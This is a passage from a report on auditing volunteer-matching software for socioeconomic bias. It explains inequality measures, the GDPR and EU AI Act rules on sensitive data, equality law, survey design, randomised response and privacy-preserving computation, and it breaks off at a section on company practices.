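The scores are additive in all three cases, but the estimate is too high in the first and too low in the last. When the shortlist requires both features, having the skill makes no difference for someone who works all week but determines whether someone who doesn't is shortlisted, so an average effect of 50 points is wrong for both.

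An auditor can avoid the problem by recording the model's decision for each combination of features and weighting it by how common that combination is in each status group. This gives the correct 25 points in the first row. However, it requires a survey that recorded both features for the same people, and it becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. A reasonable compromise is to check a few pairs that probably interact, such as distance and car access, and use the additive sum for the rest.

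The auditor should repeat the exercise for each kind of role. At Malt, inexperience counted against candidates more for full-time work than for part-time work, and briefs from large companies were stricter than those from small ones. Trustee posts and box-packing shifts are likely to differ much more.

### Measuring inequality between individuals

A platform can also measure how unequally it treats volunteers as individuals. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, works equally well for exposure, such as the number of notifications each volunteer receives. For *N* volunteers who receive *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on, it is

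Gini = Σ |*I*ₚ − *I*_q| / (2*N* × total received),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of volunteers. It is zero if everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 if one person in a large pool receives them all. Four volunteers who get 0, 0, 2 and 6 notifications have a Gini of 0.625.

The Gini coefficient is 0.625 regardless of which of the four people are low-status volunteers. If the low-status volunteers are the two who received nothing, they average 0 and the others average 4. If they are one who received nothing and the one who received 6, they average 3 and the others average 1.

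Data are therefore needed to show whether inequality between individuals tends to accompany gaps between groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) examined this on Twitter, using 269 million tweets that 174,600 Americans posted in 2021. Voter records supplied the users' age, gender, race and political affiliation. For each day, the study calculated the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets per user and the share that went to the top 1%, then checked whether group averages were further apart on more unequal days.

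The two measures were generally correlated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if they always rose and fell together, reached 0.61 for groups defined by one characteristic and 0.78 for groups defined by two, such as race and political affiliation. The correlation was weaker when the researchers compared only the worst-off group with the best-off one, and it was not significant for political affiliation alone.

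This modestly supports using the Gini coefficient as a warning sign. A single viral post could raise both measures on the same day, because it makes the distribution more unequal and raises the average of every group its author belongs to. Likes and retweets also depend on what readers enjoy, whereas the platform alone decides whether to send a notification. The study didn't measure income or class, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't show that reducing inequality would reduce the gaps.

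The coefficient is most useful for comparing two versions of the same model. According to Ghosh and colleagues, LinkedIn has reduced bias by avoiding versions that increase overall inequality in its experiments. If a food rescue platform tests a new recommender and the Gini coefficient for notifications rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a smaller set of people is getting most of the notifications, and the platform should find out who they are before launch.

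A high coefficient isn't necessarily unfair, because some volunteers want a trip every day and others want one a year. The platform could calculate it only among people who were available and had asked for invitations. But it should be careful about excluding all inactive volunteers, because some may have stopped opening the app because it never offered them anything.

### Searching for the worst-served volunteers

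A more targeted approach is to look for clusters of volunteers whom the platform serves badly. The auditor chooses an outcome, such as the notification rate among people who are free at the time, and has software search for combinations of features with unusually low rates. The search might pick out volunteers who joined in the past month, live more than five miles from the centre and are free only at weekends. As with tests of individual features, the auditor should confirm the result on people the search didn't use.

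Such a cluster can reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, but its members may not have low socioeconomic status. In the example at the start of this report, a platform notified 60 of 300 low-income volunteers and 280 of 700 others. Suppose its worst-served cluster is a well-off village where 50 volunteers, five of them on low incomes, received no notifications. If the platform raises the notification rate to 40% for both income groups in the village, it notifies two more low-income volunteers and 18 others. The overall rate rises to 20.7% for low-income volunteers and 42.6% for others, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 22.

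The villagers still deserved the invitations. But low-status volunteers may be spread over many clusters with mediocre rates, so helping the worst-served cluster first may never reach most of them.

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, which can leave a small group with poor predictions. In 2018, Hashimoto and co-authors proposed giving more weight to the examples with the largest errors. This limits how badly the model can do for any group above a chosen size, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. They were partly concerned that badly served users leave, so their group shrinks and has even less effect on training.

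A weakness of this approach is that the largest errors may have nothing to do with disadvantage. A trip claimed by accident and a record with the wrong date both look like cases the model handles badly. In 2020, Lahoti and co-authors tried to avoid focusing on such outliers by training a second model to find types of people, described by their features, for whom the first model makes many mistakes. Isolated errors don't form a recognisable type, so they should get less weight.

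*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, which reviews these methods and later ones, warns that the "least advantaged group" may still consist mainly of misclassified cases, and that concentrating on them can make a model very sensitive to outliers. Dividing people into too many groups can also reduce the model's performance considerably. One newer method in the survey gives extra weight only to examples that pass a test of statistical significance.

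Training for the worst case reduces prediction errors, but a model can predict accurately that a volunteer without a car will turn down a ten-mile trip. The training would leave that prediction unchanged, and the person would still get no invitations. It also would not help volunteers whom the platform never notified, because their records contain no errors to correct.

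## What privacy and equality law allow

European privacy law allows an auditor to ask volunteers about their income, education or parents' jobs, under conditions that a small charity can meet. The answers could replace many estimates of socioeconomic status. In most places, a platform that favours better-off volunteers breaks no law unless the gap also follows race, disability or another protected characteristic, and many equality laws don't cover volunteers.

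### Status under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has its own version. Article 9 gives extra protection to special category data, which means racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Income, education, occupation and family background aren't on the list.

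Socioeconomic details such as salary are still personal data once a platform links them to an identifiable volunteer, so the platform needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The two that suit a charity are consent and legitimate interests. Volunteers must be able to refuse consent without losing the chance of a role, so their agreement isn't freely given if a sign-up form won't continue until they enter a salary. Under legitimate interests, the platform doesn't have to ask permission, but it must have a genuine purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh its own interest against the volunteers'. Volunteers can also object. Checking whether a model treats people fairly is a plausible legitimate interest, but the platform should write down its reasoning before it collects any data.

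The platform also has to tell volunteers what the data is for and keep to that purpose. If a charity asks about household income to compare match rates, and its fundraisers later search the answers for people who might leave it money in their wills, they are using the data for a purpose the volunteers never agreed to.

The data minimisation principle limits how much the platform can ask. Comparing two income groups doesn't require anyone's exact salary, so the platform only needs to ask for one of three or four income bands. If parental occupation is enough for the audit, the platform has no reason to ask about income as well.

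### Inferred status

The GDPR still applies when a platform infers volunteers' socioeconomic status instead of asking about it, because its definition of processing includes using data as well as collecting it. If a charity looks up a volunteer's postcode in an area deprivation index and saves the score next to her name, it is processing personal data. It is also profiling her, because Article 4 defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects and gives a person's economic situation as an example.

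Kerry, the low-paid museum receptionist in the earlier example, would get a low estimated probability of having low socioeconomic status because she rents a room in a prosperous area. The estimate is misleading, but it is still personal data about her, so she can ask for a copy. The platform should be able to explain that the estimate reflects her neighbours' circumstances more than her own.

In December 2016 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined two charities, the RSPCA and the British Heart Foundation, partly because they had hired companies to profile donors by wealth without properly telling them. It fined eleven more charities in April 2017. A platform that secretly estimated volunteers' socioeconomic status for an equality audit would be making much the same mistake, although the charities were seeking donations and an older law applied.

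The ICO has also criticised companies for guessing people's protected attributes to check for bias. Its audits of AI recruitment tools, published in November 2024, found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias properly, and found that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge.

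Many platforms already hold postcodes, which they collected to find nearby roles. Article 5 of the GDPR generally treats using data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose, given suitable safeguards. A recital adds that the results should be aggregates and that nobody should use them for decisions about a particular person. A charity can therefore probably use its postcodes to compare match rates between areas, but it can't rely on the same allowance to feed each volunteer's estimated status into the ranking model.

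The published results fall outside the GDPR if they don't identify anyone. A match rate of 20% among 300 volunteers doesn't, but a table showing that one low-income person applied to be treasurer of a village hall probably identifies that person.

### Answers that reveal special category data

Some information about status also reveals special category data, the types of data listed in Article 9. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law under which officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, were published online. The court held that a partner's name, though not special category data in itself, counted as such because it can reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy were health data, even if the medicine needed no prescription and the customer was only probably the person who would take it.

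A questionnaire about socioeconomic status can easily produce data of this kind. Naming a disability benefit reveals a lot about someone's health, even though receiving state benefits in general reveals little. The question "Why aren't you working?" may lead people to disclose a diagnosis. A volunteer whose father was a rabbi may reveal her religion by answering a question about parental occupation.

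The ICO's guidance is somewhat more permissive about inferences. Whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A list of surnames doesn't become ethnicity data just because some surnames are more common in one ethnic group, but it probably does if an auditor uses it to estimate ethnicity, as American regulators did for borrowers. An estimate of income from a postcode alone should fall outside the special categories.

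Short lists of answers are safer than text boxes. If an auditor wants ethnicity or health data, the platform needs a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, which for most charities will be explicit consent. UK law also has a condition for equality monitoring that doesn't require consent. It covers ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not socioeconomic status, because recording status needs no such condition. The organisation can't use data collected under this condition to make decisions about a particular person.

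The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 on a position that would make personal data easier to use for training AI. On 17 November, the news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned on its page about the proposals, *Digitaler Omnibus*, so the existing rules continue to apply.

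### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment software. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, have to examine their data for bias. A provider looking for racial bias needs to know people's race, but the GDPR restricts the processing of that data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers process special category data, which includes data on race, exceptionally, when it was strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias.

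The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) deleted that article and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. Article 4a still covers providers of high-risk systems, but it also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems. A charity with ordinary matching software can now rely on it, at least in principle.

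The conditions are the same as before. The organisation must limit reuse of the data, protect it with strong security such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. Two further conditions could cause difficulties for volunteer platforms:

- *Other data must be inadequate.* The organisation can use special category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively. A platform would need to explain why an altered-profile experiment, for example, wasn't enough.
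- *Other parties must not have access.* A charity without a statistician might want to send its ethnicity data to a university, and this condition appears to rule that out.

For a system that isn't high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 4a specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A European food rescue platform would fit that description if, like 412 Food Rescue, it retrained its model on the trips volunteers claimed after receiving notifications. But Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in these systems.

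Data protection authorities wanted the permission to stay narrow. According to the National Law Review, their joint opinion of 20 January 2026 recommended keeping the requirement of strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text requires strict necessity in every case.

Article 4a makes little difference to data on socioeconomic status. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act takes its definition of special categories from the GDPR. That definition doesn't include income or education, so a platform doesn't need Article 4a's permission to record them, although deleting the data promptly and restricting access would still be sensible. The article becomes relevant if the auditor wants to know whether a gap by status is also a gap by race, or if a question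 about benefits reveals disabilities.

### Whether volunteer selection counts as employment

The Act's high-risk areas include "employment, workers' management and access to self-employment", which includes software for recruiting or selecting people and for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A provider must check its data for bias if volunteer matching belongs in this area, and is otherwise allowed but not required to. Charities have no general exemption, and the Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that supply a system free of charge.

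The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation. The draft starts from EU case law, which defines a worker as someone who performs services under another person's direction for remuneration. Most volunteers don't meet that definition because they are unpaid. But the Commission treats "worker" as only one element of the category and wants the category to cover a broad range of arrangements that constitute work. Its discussion of who is covered mentions freelancers and platform workers but not volunteers.

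The Commission's description of recruitment gives some support for including volunteers. It refers to preparing a new "work-related relationship" and mentions a contract only "if applicable". A volunteer with a supervisor, fixed hours and a six-month assignment is in a relationship much like work. But the reason for regulating these systems is their effect on careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, and volunteering to pack boxes on a Saturday affects none of those.

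Most unpaid roles are therefore probably outside the category. Full-time placements with a living allowance and roles that regularly lead to paid jobs are harder to classify. An employer that chose its staff from people doing unpaid trials probably couldn't keep its selection software out of the category by calling them volunteers.

The draft's examples suggest what would happen if volunteers did count.

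| Example in the Commission's draft | Treatment | Closest volunteer system |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | UNV's relevance scores |
| Software withholds delivery slots from workers who accept fewer jobs or respond slowly | High-risk | Notifications based on past food rescue trips |
| A candidate uses software to rank vacancies, and only the candidate sees the results | Outside the recruitment category | A volunteer's own search for roles |
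| Software looks for bias in past human hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | An audit of coordinators' past placements |

The second row closely resembles food rescue, except for the pay. An app that learns to notify quick responders makes access to tasks depend on past behaviour.

A high-risk system would remain high-risk even if a human recruiter made the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, such as a model that predicts a volunteer's reliability from past shifts.

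Nobody has to comply with these duties yet because the Omnibus postponed them. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the checks for deployers. The Commission could settle the question earlier by adding an example about volunteers to its final guidelines.

### Volunteers and status in British and American law

In 2012 the UK Supreme Court decided that a volunteer could not use employment discrimination law. The claimant, known as X, gave unpaid legal advice at the Mid Sussex Citizens Advice Bureau. She had HIV, and alleged that the bureau had asked her to stop coming because of her disability. Her volunteer agreement was expressly binding in honour only, so she had no contract. X argued that her role was still an "occupation" under the EU directive on equal treatment at work. The court disagreed, partly because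 the European Parliament had proposed extending the directive to voluntary work and the member states had not adopted the change.

The court never ruled on whether the bureau had treated X unfairly. A volunteer with a contract might get a different result, and other volunteers might argue that a platform provides them with a service, which a different part of the Equality Act 2010 covers. Neither argument would help someone whose only complaint is about class, because socioeconomic status isn't one of the Act's nine protected characteristics.

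The Act's socio-economic duty requires certain public bodies to consider, when they make strategic decisions, how to reduce inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty took effect in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring it into force in England. The duty could give a Welsh council a reason to ask who benefits from its volunteering strategy, but it doesn't bind an ordinary charity, and an individual can't sue for a breach of it.

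American federal employment law covers race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information, but not socioeconomic status. Courts differ on whether it covers volunteers. In 1997 the federal appeals court for New York rejected a harassment claim by a student on an unpaid hospital placement, reasoning that someone who receives no substantial benefits isn't an employee. In 2011 the appeals court for Ohio treated pay as only one of several factors in whether volunteer firefighters are employees.

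American privacy law varies widely by state. California's main privacy statute applies to for-profit businesses, so it does not cover most charities, while Colorado's also covers nonprofits. Many American platforms could therefore collect income data with fewer formalities than a European one, but their volunteers would have less reason to trust them with it.

### Places that protect social condition

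Some legislatures have outlawed discrimination by class. The Canadian province of New Brunswick prohibits discrimination based on social condition, which its Human Rights Act defines as belonging to a socially identifiable group that suffers disadvantage because of its source of income, occupation or level of education. Quebec's charter also prohibits discrimination based on social condition.

New Brunswick's definition refers to the source of a person's income rather than the amount, so a platform that treated people on welfare worse than people with wages could face a claim, while a gap between high and low earners might not be enough for one. An auditor there should group people by qualification, type of job and main source of income. A volunteer would still need to show that the law applies to volunteering or to the platform's services.

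France has prohibited discrimination by place of residence since 2014, and discrimination based on particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation since 2016. The first rule could apply directly to a model that uses postcodes. The second covers only vulnerability that is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. A platform that has never recorded income could argue that it didn't know which volunteers were poor, so the law may discourage it from finding out.

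The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists social origin and property among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. It mainly binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law, so it gives a volunteer no simple claim against a charity. But it supports the view that bias based on socioeconomic status can harm fundamental rights.

### The argument for collecting data

In 2016 Žliobaitė and Custers argued that a developer may need sensitive data to make a model fair. Nobody can calculate a gap between groups without knowing who is in each group, but they also argued that even a developer who already knows about the gap may be unable to correct it properly without the data.

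In an invented example, coordinators give volunteers one point for each year of committee experience and subtract four points from anyone of low socioeconomic status. Half the volunteers are of low status. They average two years' experience and the others average six, with a variance of 4 within each group. The variance across all volunteers is 8, because the difference between the group averages adds another 4.

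A developer removes status from the data and fits a straight line that predicts the ratings from experience. Because low-status volunteers tend to have less experience, the model blames part of their penalty on inexperience. The weight it learns is

1 + 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 4) / 8 = 1.5 points per year.

The model now gives each year of experience 1.5 points instead of the correct one point. The average gap between the groups is 8 points in the coordinators' ratings and 6 points in the model's. If the developer includes status during training, the model can separate the effect of experience from that of status and recover the correct weight. The developer then removes the status penalty and ranks everyone on experience alone, which reduces the gap to 4 points. This is essentially what Žliobaitė and Custers recommend. The platform needs to know the status of the people in the training data, but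 not of each new volunteer.

The method depends on accurate status data and a model with roughly the right form. It also leaves the 4-point gap in experience, which may be unfair if the role doesn't need committee experience.

Andrus and co-authors found in 2021 that demographic data is difficult to get in practice. They interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness, many of whom described legal concerns and company policies that kept them from the data. Those who could get it often doubted its quality. A volunteer coordinator who wants to investigate a gap may find that colleagues see the question itself as a privacy risk.

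### The argument against collecting data

Some people who want fairness audits are also wary of collecting the data they require. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) warn that an organisation can put people in the wrong category, use their data in ways they never agreed to, or subject a disadvantaged group to closer surveillance. By choosing the categories, it also gains the power to define what belonging to the group means.

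Governments have used data on economic circumstances against poorer people. The Dutch system SyRI combined employment, benefits, housing and other records to flag possible welfare fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. A food bank has no such powers, but any volunteers who claim benefits could reasonably wonder who else will see their answers.

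Charities can also lose data. In 2020 hackers stole records from Blackbaud, whose software many charities use to manage donors. American state attorneys general said the exposed data included information about people's employment and wealth, and in 2023 Blackbaud agreed to pay $49.5 million to settle with them. Many of the people affected had given their details to a charity and had probably never heard of Blackbaud.

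Even without a data breach, coordinators who can see that someone is of low status may assume that the person will cancel or can't manage a budget. The language models that acted as school counsellors rated students' prospects lower when a description included the label "low-income", and coordinators might react similarly. Asking about income may also drive volunteers away. Someone who offers to deliver food and is then asked what she earns may feel that the charity has mistaken her for a client.

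These are strong objections to putting income on a volunteer's profile, but weaker ones to asking about it at all, because a platform can ask later, make the question optional and keep the answers away from coordinators. Even with good safeguards, asking is hard to justify if the charity does not intend to change anything.

### Willingness to disclose income and background

Direct evidence about volunteers is scarce, so most of what is known comes from surveys and employers. Questions about income are among those people skip most often. In their 2007 review of sensitive survey questions, Tourangeau and Yan reported that about 8% of women in an American survey about family life didn't answer the question on household income, compared with about 3% for the number of male sexual partners. Those women had already agreed to a long interview, so people might skip the income question more often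 on a charity's form.

The people who decline to answer may also differ from those who do. In 2019 Bollinger and co-authors linked American survey answers to official earnings records, which included people who hadn't told the interviewer what they earned. People with very low and very high earnings were the least likely to answer. An auditor comparing poor volunteers with rich ones would therefore be missing many of the poorest and richest.

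Questions about family background seem easier to answer than questions about income. KPMG's British firm collected enough answers about parental occupation to publish pay gaps by class in 2021. Employees of a large firm can see why it might ask, and the answer describes their parents' circumstances, not their own salary. A food bank can't assume people will respond the same way, particularly if they are unsure whether they will fit in, which was a common worry in the Points of Light survey.

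People may be more willing to disclose their income once the platform has given them a role, which can hide a gap. In the earlier example, a platform notified 60 of its 300 low-income volunteers (20%) and 280 of the other 700 (40%). Suppose 80% of the notified low-income volunteers disclose their income, but only 40% of those who weren't notified do. Of the 144 low-income volunteers who disclose, 48 were notified, a rate of 33%. If notification doesn't affect disclosure in the other group, its measured rate stays at 40%. The auditor would then find a gap of about 7 points instead of the true 20.

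A high response rate would reduce this problem, but making the question compulsory would create others. Some people would leave or invent an answer, and in Europe the platform could no longer claim that users had freely consented.

### Which objections apply to aggregate audits

An audit that compares areas, or estimates group rates from postcodes, avoids several of these objections. Volunteers don't have to answer intrusive questions, and coordinators don't see labels on their profiles. If the auditor deletes each volunteer's estimated probability of belonging to a group after the calculation, hackers can't steal it. They could still steal the postcodes, but the platform already held those.

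An organisation can still misuse the figures by acting against a whole area instead of one person. If a platform learned that volunteers from its poorest district cancel more often, it could stop notifying them. Publishing the cancellation rate without explaining that buses there are unreliable could also stigmatise people who have never cancelled. The risk of identifying individuals returns when groups are small, so the platform should combine or withhold figures for roles with few applicants.

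Secrecy damages trust in an aggregate audit too. British charities estimated donors' wealth without asking the donors any questions, which was part of the complaint against the charities. A platform should tell volunteers that it uses postcodes to check for unequal treatment and give them a way to object.

Estimating status from area data strengthens the objection about wrong categories in one respect, because volunteers can't correct an estimate that groups them with their neighbours. The objection matters less if nobody treats the estimate as a fact about an individual, although the estimated gap can still miss unequal treatment of neighbours. Žliobaitė and Custers' method for separating the coordinators' penalty from the value of experience also can't be used with area totals, because it needs each person's status in the training data.

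## Measuring status in a small protected sample

An audit based on postcodes can miss unequal treatment of neighbours, while recording everyone's socioeconomic status creates data that someone could misuse. A platform can instead ask a sample of volunteers about their status, keep the answers out of the matching system, and use them only to check its estimates. Bogen (2024) calls this partial collection in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology. This approach seems common among technology companies that have started to look for discrimination in their products.

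### What a sample can check

In the earlier two-area example, the weighted estimate of the gap in match rates was 9.5 points. That estimate is based on the assumption that volunteers in the same area had equal chances of being matched, whatever their status. Suppose 200 volunteers in Area A answer a survey. Half of them have low status, as the census figures suggested, and the platform matched 12 of those 100 and 28 of the other 100. The gap within Area A is 16 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the assumption is very probably wrong. Unless Area B has the opposite pattern, the overall gap is wider than 9.5 points.

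The auditor can use the same survey to check the census figures. If 160 of the 200 people surveyed had low status, the auditor would know that Area A's volunteers don't resemble its residents.

About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have answered a voluntary survey that includes race and ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) compared those answers with three versions of a method that estimates race from names and locations. Adding first names brought no meaningful improvement, and leaving out location made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the standard version, which uses surname and location. The comparison covers only people who chose to answer, and they differ measurably from those who didn't.

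### Which questions to ask

Three questions are enough for most audits: a parent's occupation, the volunteer's own highest qualification, and a household income band.

The Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023) includes a question for British surveys about the job the main earner in the respondent's household had when the respondent was about 14. The possible answers are five groups of occupations, "I don't know" and "Prefer not to say". Kerry, whose father drove a bus and whose mother cleaned offices, would choose the group that includes lorry drivers and cleaners. The full standard has eight questions, some about the size of the employer, but a charity can manage without most of them. The Social Mobility Commission, a British public body, calls the main earner's occupation the single best measure of a person's background in its guidance for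 employers, according to an article from Government Events.

Parental income would be a poor substitute because many people never knew what their parents earned. According to a UK government policy paper, parental income is much harder to measure than parental occupation, and parental education is easier to measure than either.

Free school meals are another popular measure, but the standard's question applies only to people who finished school in the UK after 1980, so it would miss most retired volunteers. Questions about the name of someone's school or their childhood postcode are also best avoided, because the answers could identify people. These questions had the lowest response rates in a UK government test of background questions, at 87.6% and 85.7% of participants.

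### Who should hold the answers

The simplest safeguard is a trusted third party, such as a university department, which holds the answers so that the charity never sees them. It could work like this:

1. The platform picks volunteers at random and sends each one a survey link containing a random code.
2. The university collects the answers and stores them by code, without names.
3. The platform sends the university a list of the codes, showing the type of role each person applied for and whether they got it.
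4. The university combines the two lists and returns only totals, such as "12 of 100 low-status applicants placed".
5. Once both sides have checked the totals, the university deletes the answers and the platform deletes its list of codes.

The platform can match codes to names but can't see the answers, while the university sees only the answers and their codes. They could still identify people by sharing their lists, so they need a written agreement not to. The platform should also send only broad types of role, because an unusual role could identify the applicant. Socioeconomic status isn't special category data, so the AI Act's condition against giving other parties access to such data doesn't apply.

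The invitation should say when the individual answers will be deleted. A month after the survey closes is probably enough time to find mistakes. The charity can keep the totals to compare with next year's, but it won't be able to break down the old answers in a new way.

People seem to care who runs such a scheme. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 European job seekers about sharing sensitive data to check hiring software for bias. They trusted research centres more than companies. They put privacy risks first when ranking a scheme's features directly, but the scheme's fairness purpose and the payment mattered more when they chose between imaginary schemes. A charity's invitation should therefore explain what it will do if it finds a gap, as well as how it will protect the answers. The choices were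 hypothetical, and volunteers have less at stake than job seekers.

### Correcting for people who decline

Voluntary surveys tend to have low response rates, and Bogen warns that some communities are likelier than others to decline or to give a false answer. Part of the problem is easy to correct. Suppose a platform surveys all 1,000 volunteers in each of the two areas, and 30% respond in Area A but 60% in Area B. If respondents are typical of their areas, 150 of the 300 in Area A and 60 of the 600 in Area B have low status. That is 23% of the answers, although the true share is 30%. To correct this, the auditor divides each area's count by its response rate:

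150 / 0.3 + 60 / 0.6 = 600 low-status volunteers out of 2,000, or 30%.

Weighting fails when the people who answer differ from their neighbours who don't. In the previous section's example, low-income volunteers were more likely to disclose their income if the platform had notified them, and the measured gap was 7 points when the true gap was 20. Suppose 60% of the other volunteers disclose their income, whether or not they were notified. Weighting the answers so that notified people count in their true proportion gives match rates of about 29% and 36%. The measured gap is then 6 points, slightly less accurate than the unweighted result.

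LinkedIn had a similar problem with a more elaborate form of weighting. According to Osoba and colleagues, the corrected figures showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to calibrate. LinkedIn rejected the approach, partly because each new AI system would have needed its own correction.

It's better to prevent the problem by surveying people soon after they register, before the model has had much chance to treat them differently. The university can also follow up a random selection of those who didn't reply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people answer and 30% of them have low status. If reminders and phone calls reach 100 of the other 600, and 45% of these have low status, the combined estimate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 45%, or 39%. Paying respondents may also help, though Bogen cautions that it can lead organisations to collect more data than they need.

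Some people will never answer, and the report should allow for them. If 800 of 1,000 people respond and 240 have low status, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 44%.

### Randomised response

Volunteers who don't trust anyone with their answer can hide it using randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for questions that people might not answer honestly. In one version, each volunteer privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Is your household income below £25,000?" If the coin lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever their income.

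Half the volunteers tell the truth, and a quarter say yes because of the second toss, so

share who say yes = 0.5 × true share + 0.25.

A low-income volunteer says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so if 40% say yes, the estimated share with low incomes is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. No one can tell which of the yeses are real, but a yes has a Bayes factor of 3 and raises the probability that a volunteer has a low income from 30% to 56%. A no lowers it to 12.5%.

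The privacy comes at the cost of precision. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.5 = 3.1 points,

compared with √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, if everyone answers directly and truthfully. The platform would need nearly 4,600 randomised answers to match the precision of 1,000 direct ones.

The method also relies on people following odd instructions. If one person in ten ignores the coin and always says no, the share of yeses falls to 36% and the estimate to 22%. That error is larger than the standard error, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it. For parental occupation, which people seem fairly willing to give, a direct question is better. Randomised response makes more sense for income, but only if a pilot shows that volunteers understand it.

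### Why comparing roles takes far more answers

A sample large enough to estimate the share of low-status volunteers well may be much too small to compare their match rate with everyone else's. The auditor has to split the sample by status and then by role, and the smallest group limits the precision of the comparison. The table assumes that 30% of respondents have low status and that the true match rates are 20% for them and 40% for everyone else.

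| Answers | Low-status respondents | Standard error of the gap, direct answers | Standard error of the gap, randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 across all roles | 300 | 3 points | 7 points |
| 200 for one type of role | 60 | 7 points | 15 points |
| 50 for a single role | 15 | 13 points | 31 points |

A gap of 20 points is unmistakable with 1,000 direct answers but could easily be chance with 50. The platform would need 1,000 answers per role, or 20,000 in total, to get a standard error of 3 points for each of 20 roles.

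Randomised answers give a less precise estimate because the coin flip puts some people in the wrong group. People who say yes would have a match rate of 29% and people who say no 38%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 20. Correcting for the coin flip more than doubles both the gap and its standard error.

Grouping similar roles also helps here, and the platform can invite more people from the groups that matter most. For trustee posts, it could invite every applicant instead of a sample.

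### Secure computation and added noise

With secure multi-party computation, several organisations can calculate a result from data that none of them can read. One method is to split each answer into random-looking numbers called shares. In the example below, an answer of 1 means low status and 0 means not low status. The first two shares are random, and the third makes the sum end in 01 or 00 to match the answer.

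| Volunteer | Answer | University's share | Council's share | Charity network's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 81 | 83 |
| Second | 0 | 54 | 12 | 34 |
| Third | 1 | 90 | 65 | 46 |
| Last two digits of the total | | 81 | 58 | 63 |

Each organisation adds up its own column and reveals only the last two digits of its total. The three totals sum to 202, and the last two digits, 02, mean that two of the volunteers have low status. With 100 or more volunteers, the organisations would need to keep more digits. Nobody can learn anything from the university's 37 alone, because 37 is equally likely for either answer. To count the low-status volunteers who got a role, the organisations add only the shares of everyone who got one.

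*Blind Justice* (2018) proposed encrypting sensitive attributes in this way so that a regulator could check whether a company's model was fair. According to He and colleagues, the Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses secure computation to measure pay gaps without anyone revealing private figures. But the protection starts only when someone splits the answer. In the scheme He and colleagues describe, a trusted third party receives the answer first, so it could in principle keep a copy. Splitting the answer on the volunteer's own phone would avoid this.

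Even totals can reveal individual answers. If a charity reports 41 low-status volunteers in May and 42 in June, and only one person joined in between, everyone can work out that person's status. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that for any possible result

P(result with one person's answer) ≤ e^ε × P(result with a different answer from that person).

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. The coin toss described above satisfies this rule with an *ε* of about 1.1, because a yes is three times as likely from one group as from the other and e^1.1 is about 3. For a published count, an *ε* of 0.5 typically means noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 people. Noise of that size hardly matters when 60 of 300 people got a role, but it could substantially change a result of 2 out of 15. He and colleagues cite research by Zaccour and co-authors in which fairness measures were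 reliable at this level of privacy with 1,000 people, while an *ε* of 0.05 required more than 5,000.

### What Airbnb, Meta and LinkedIn did

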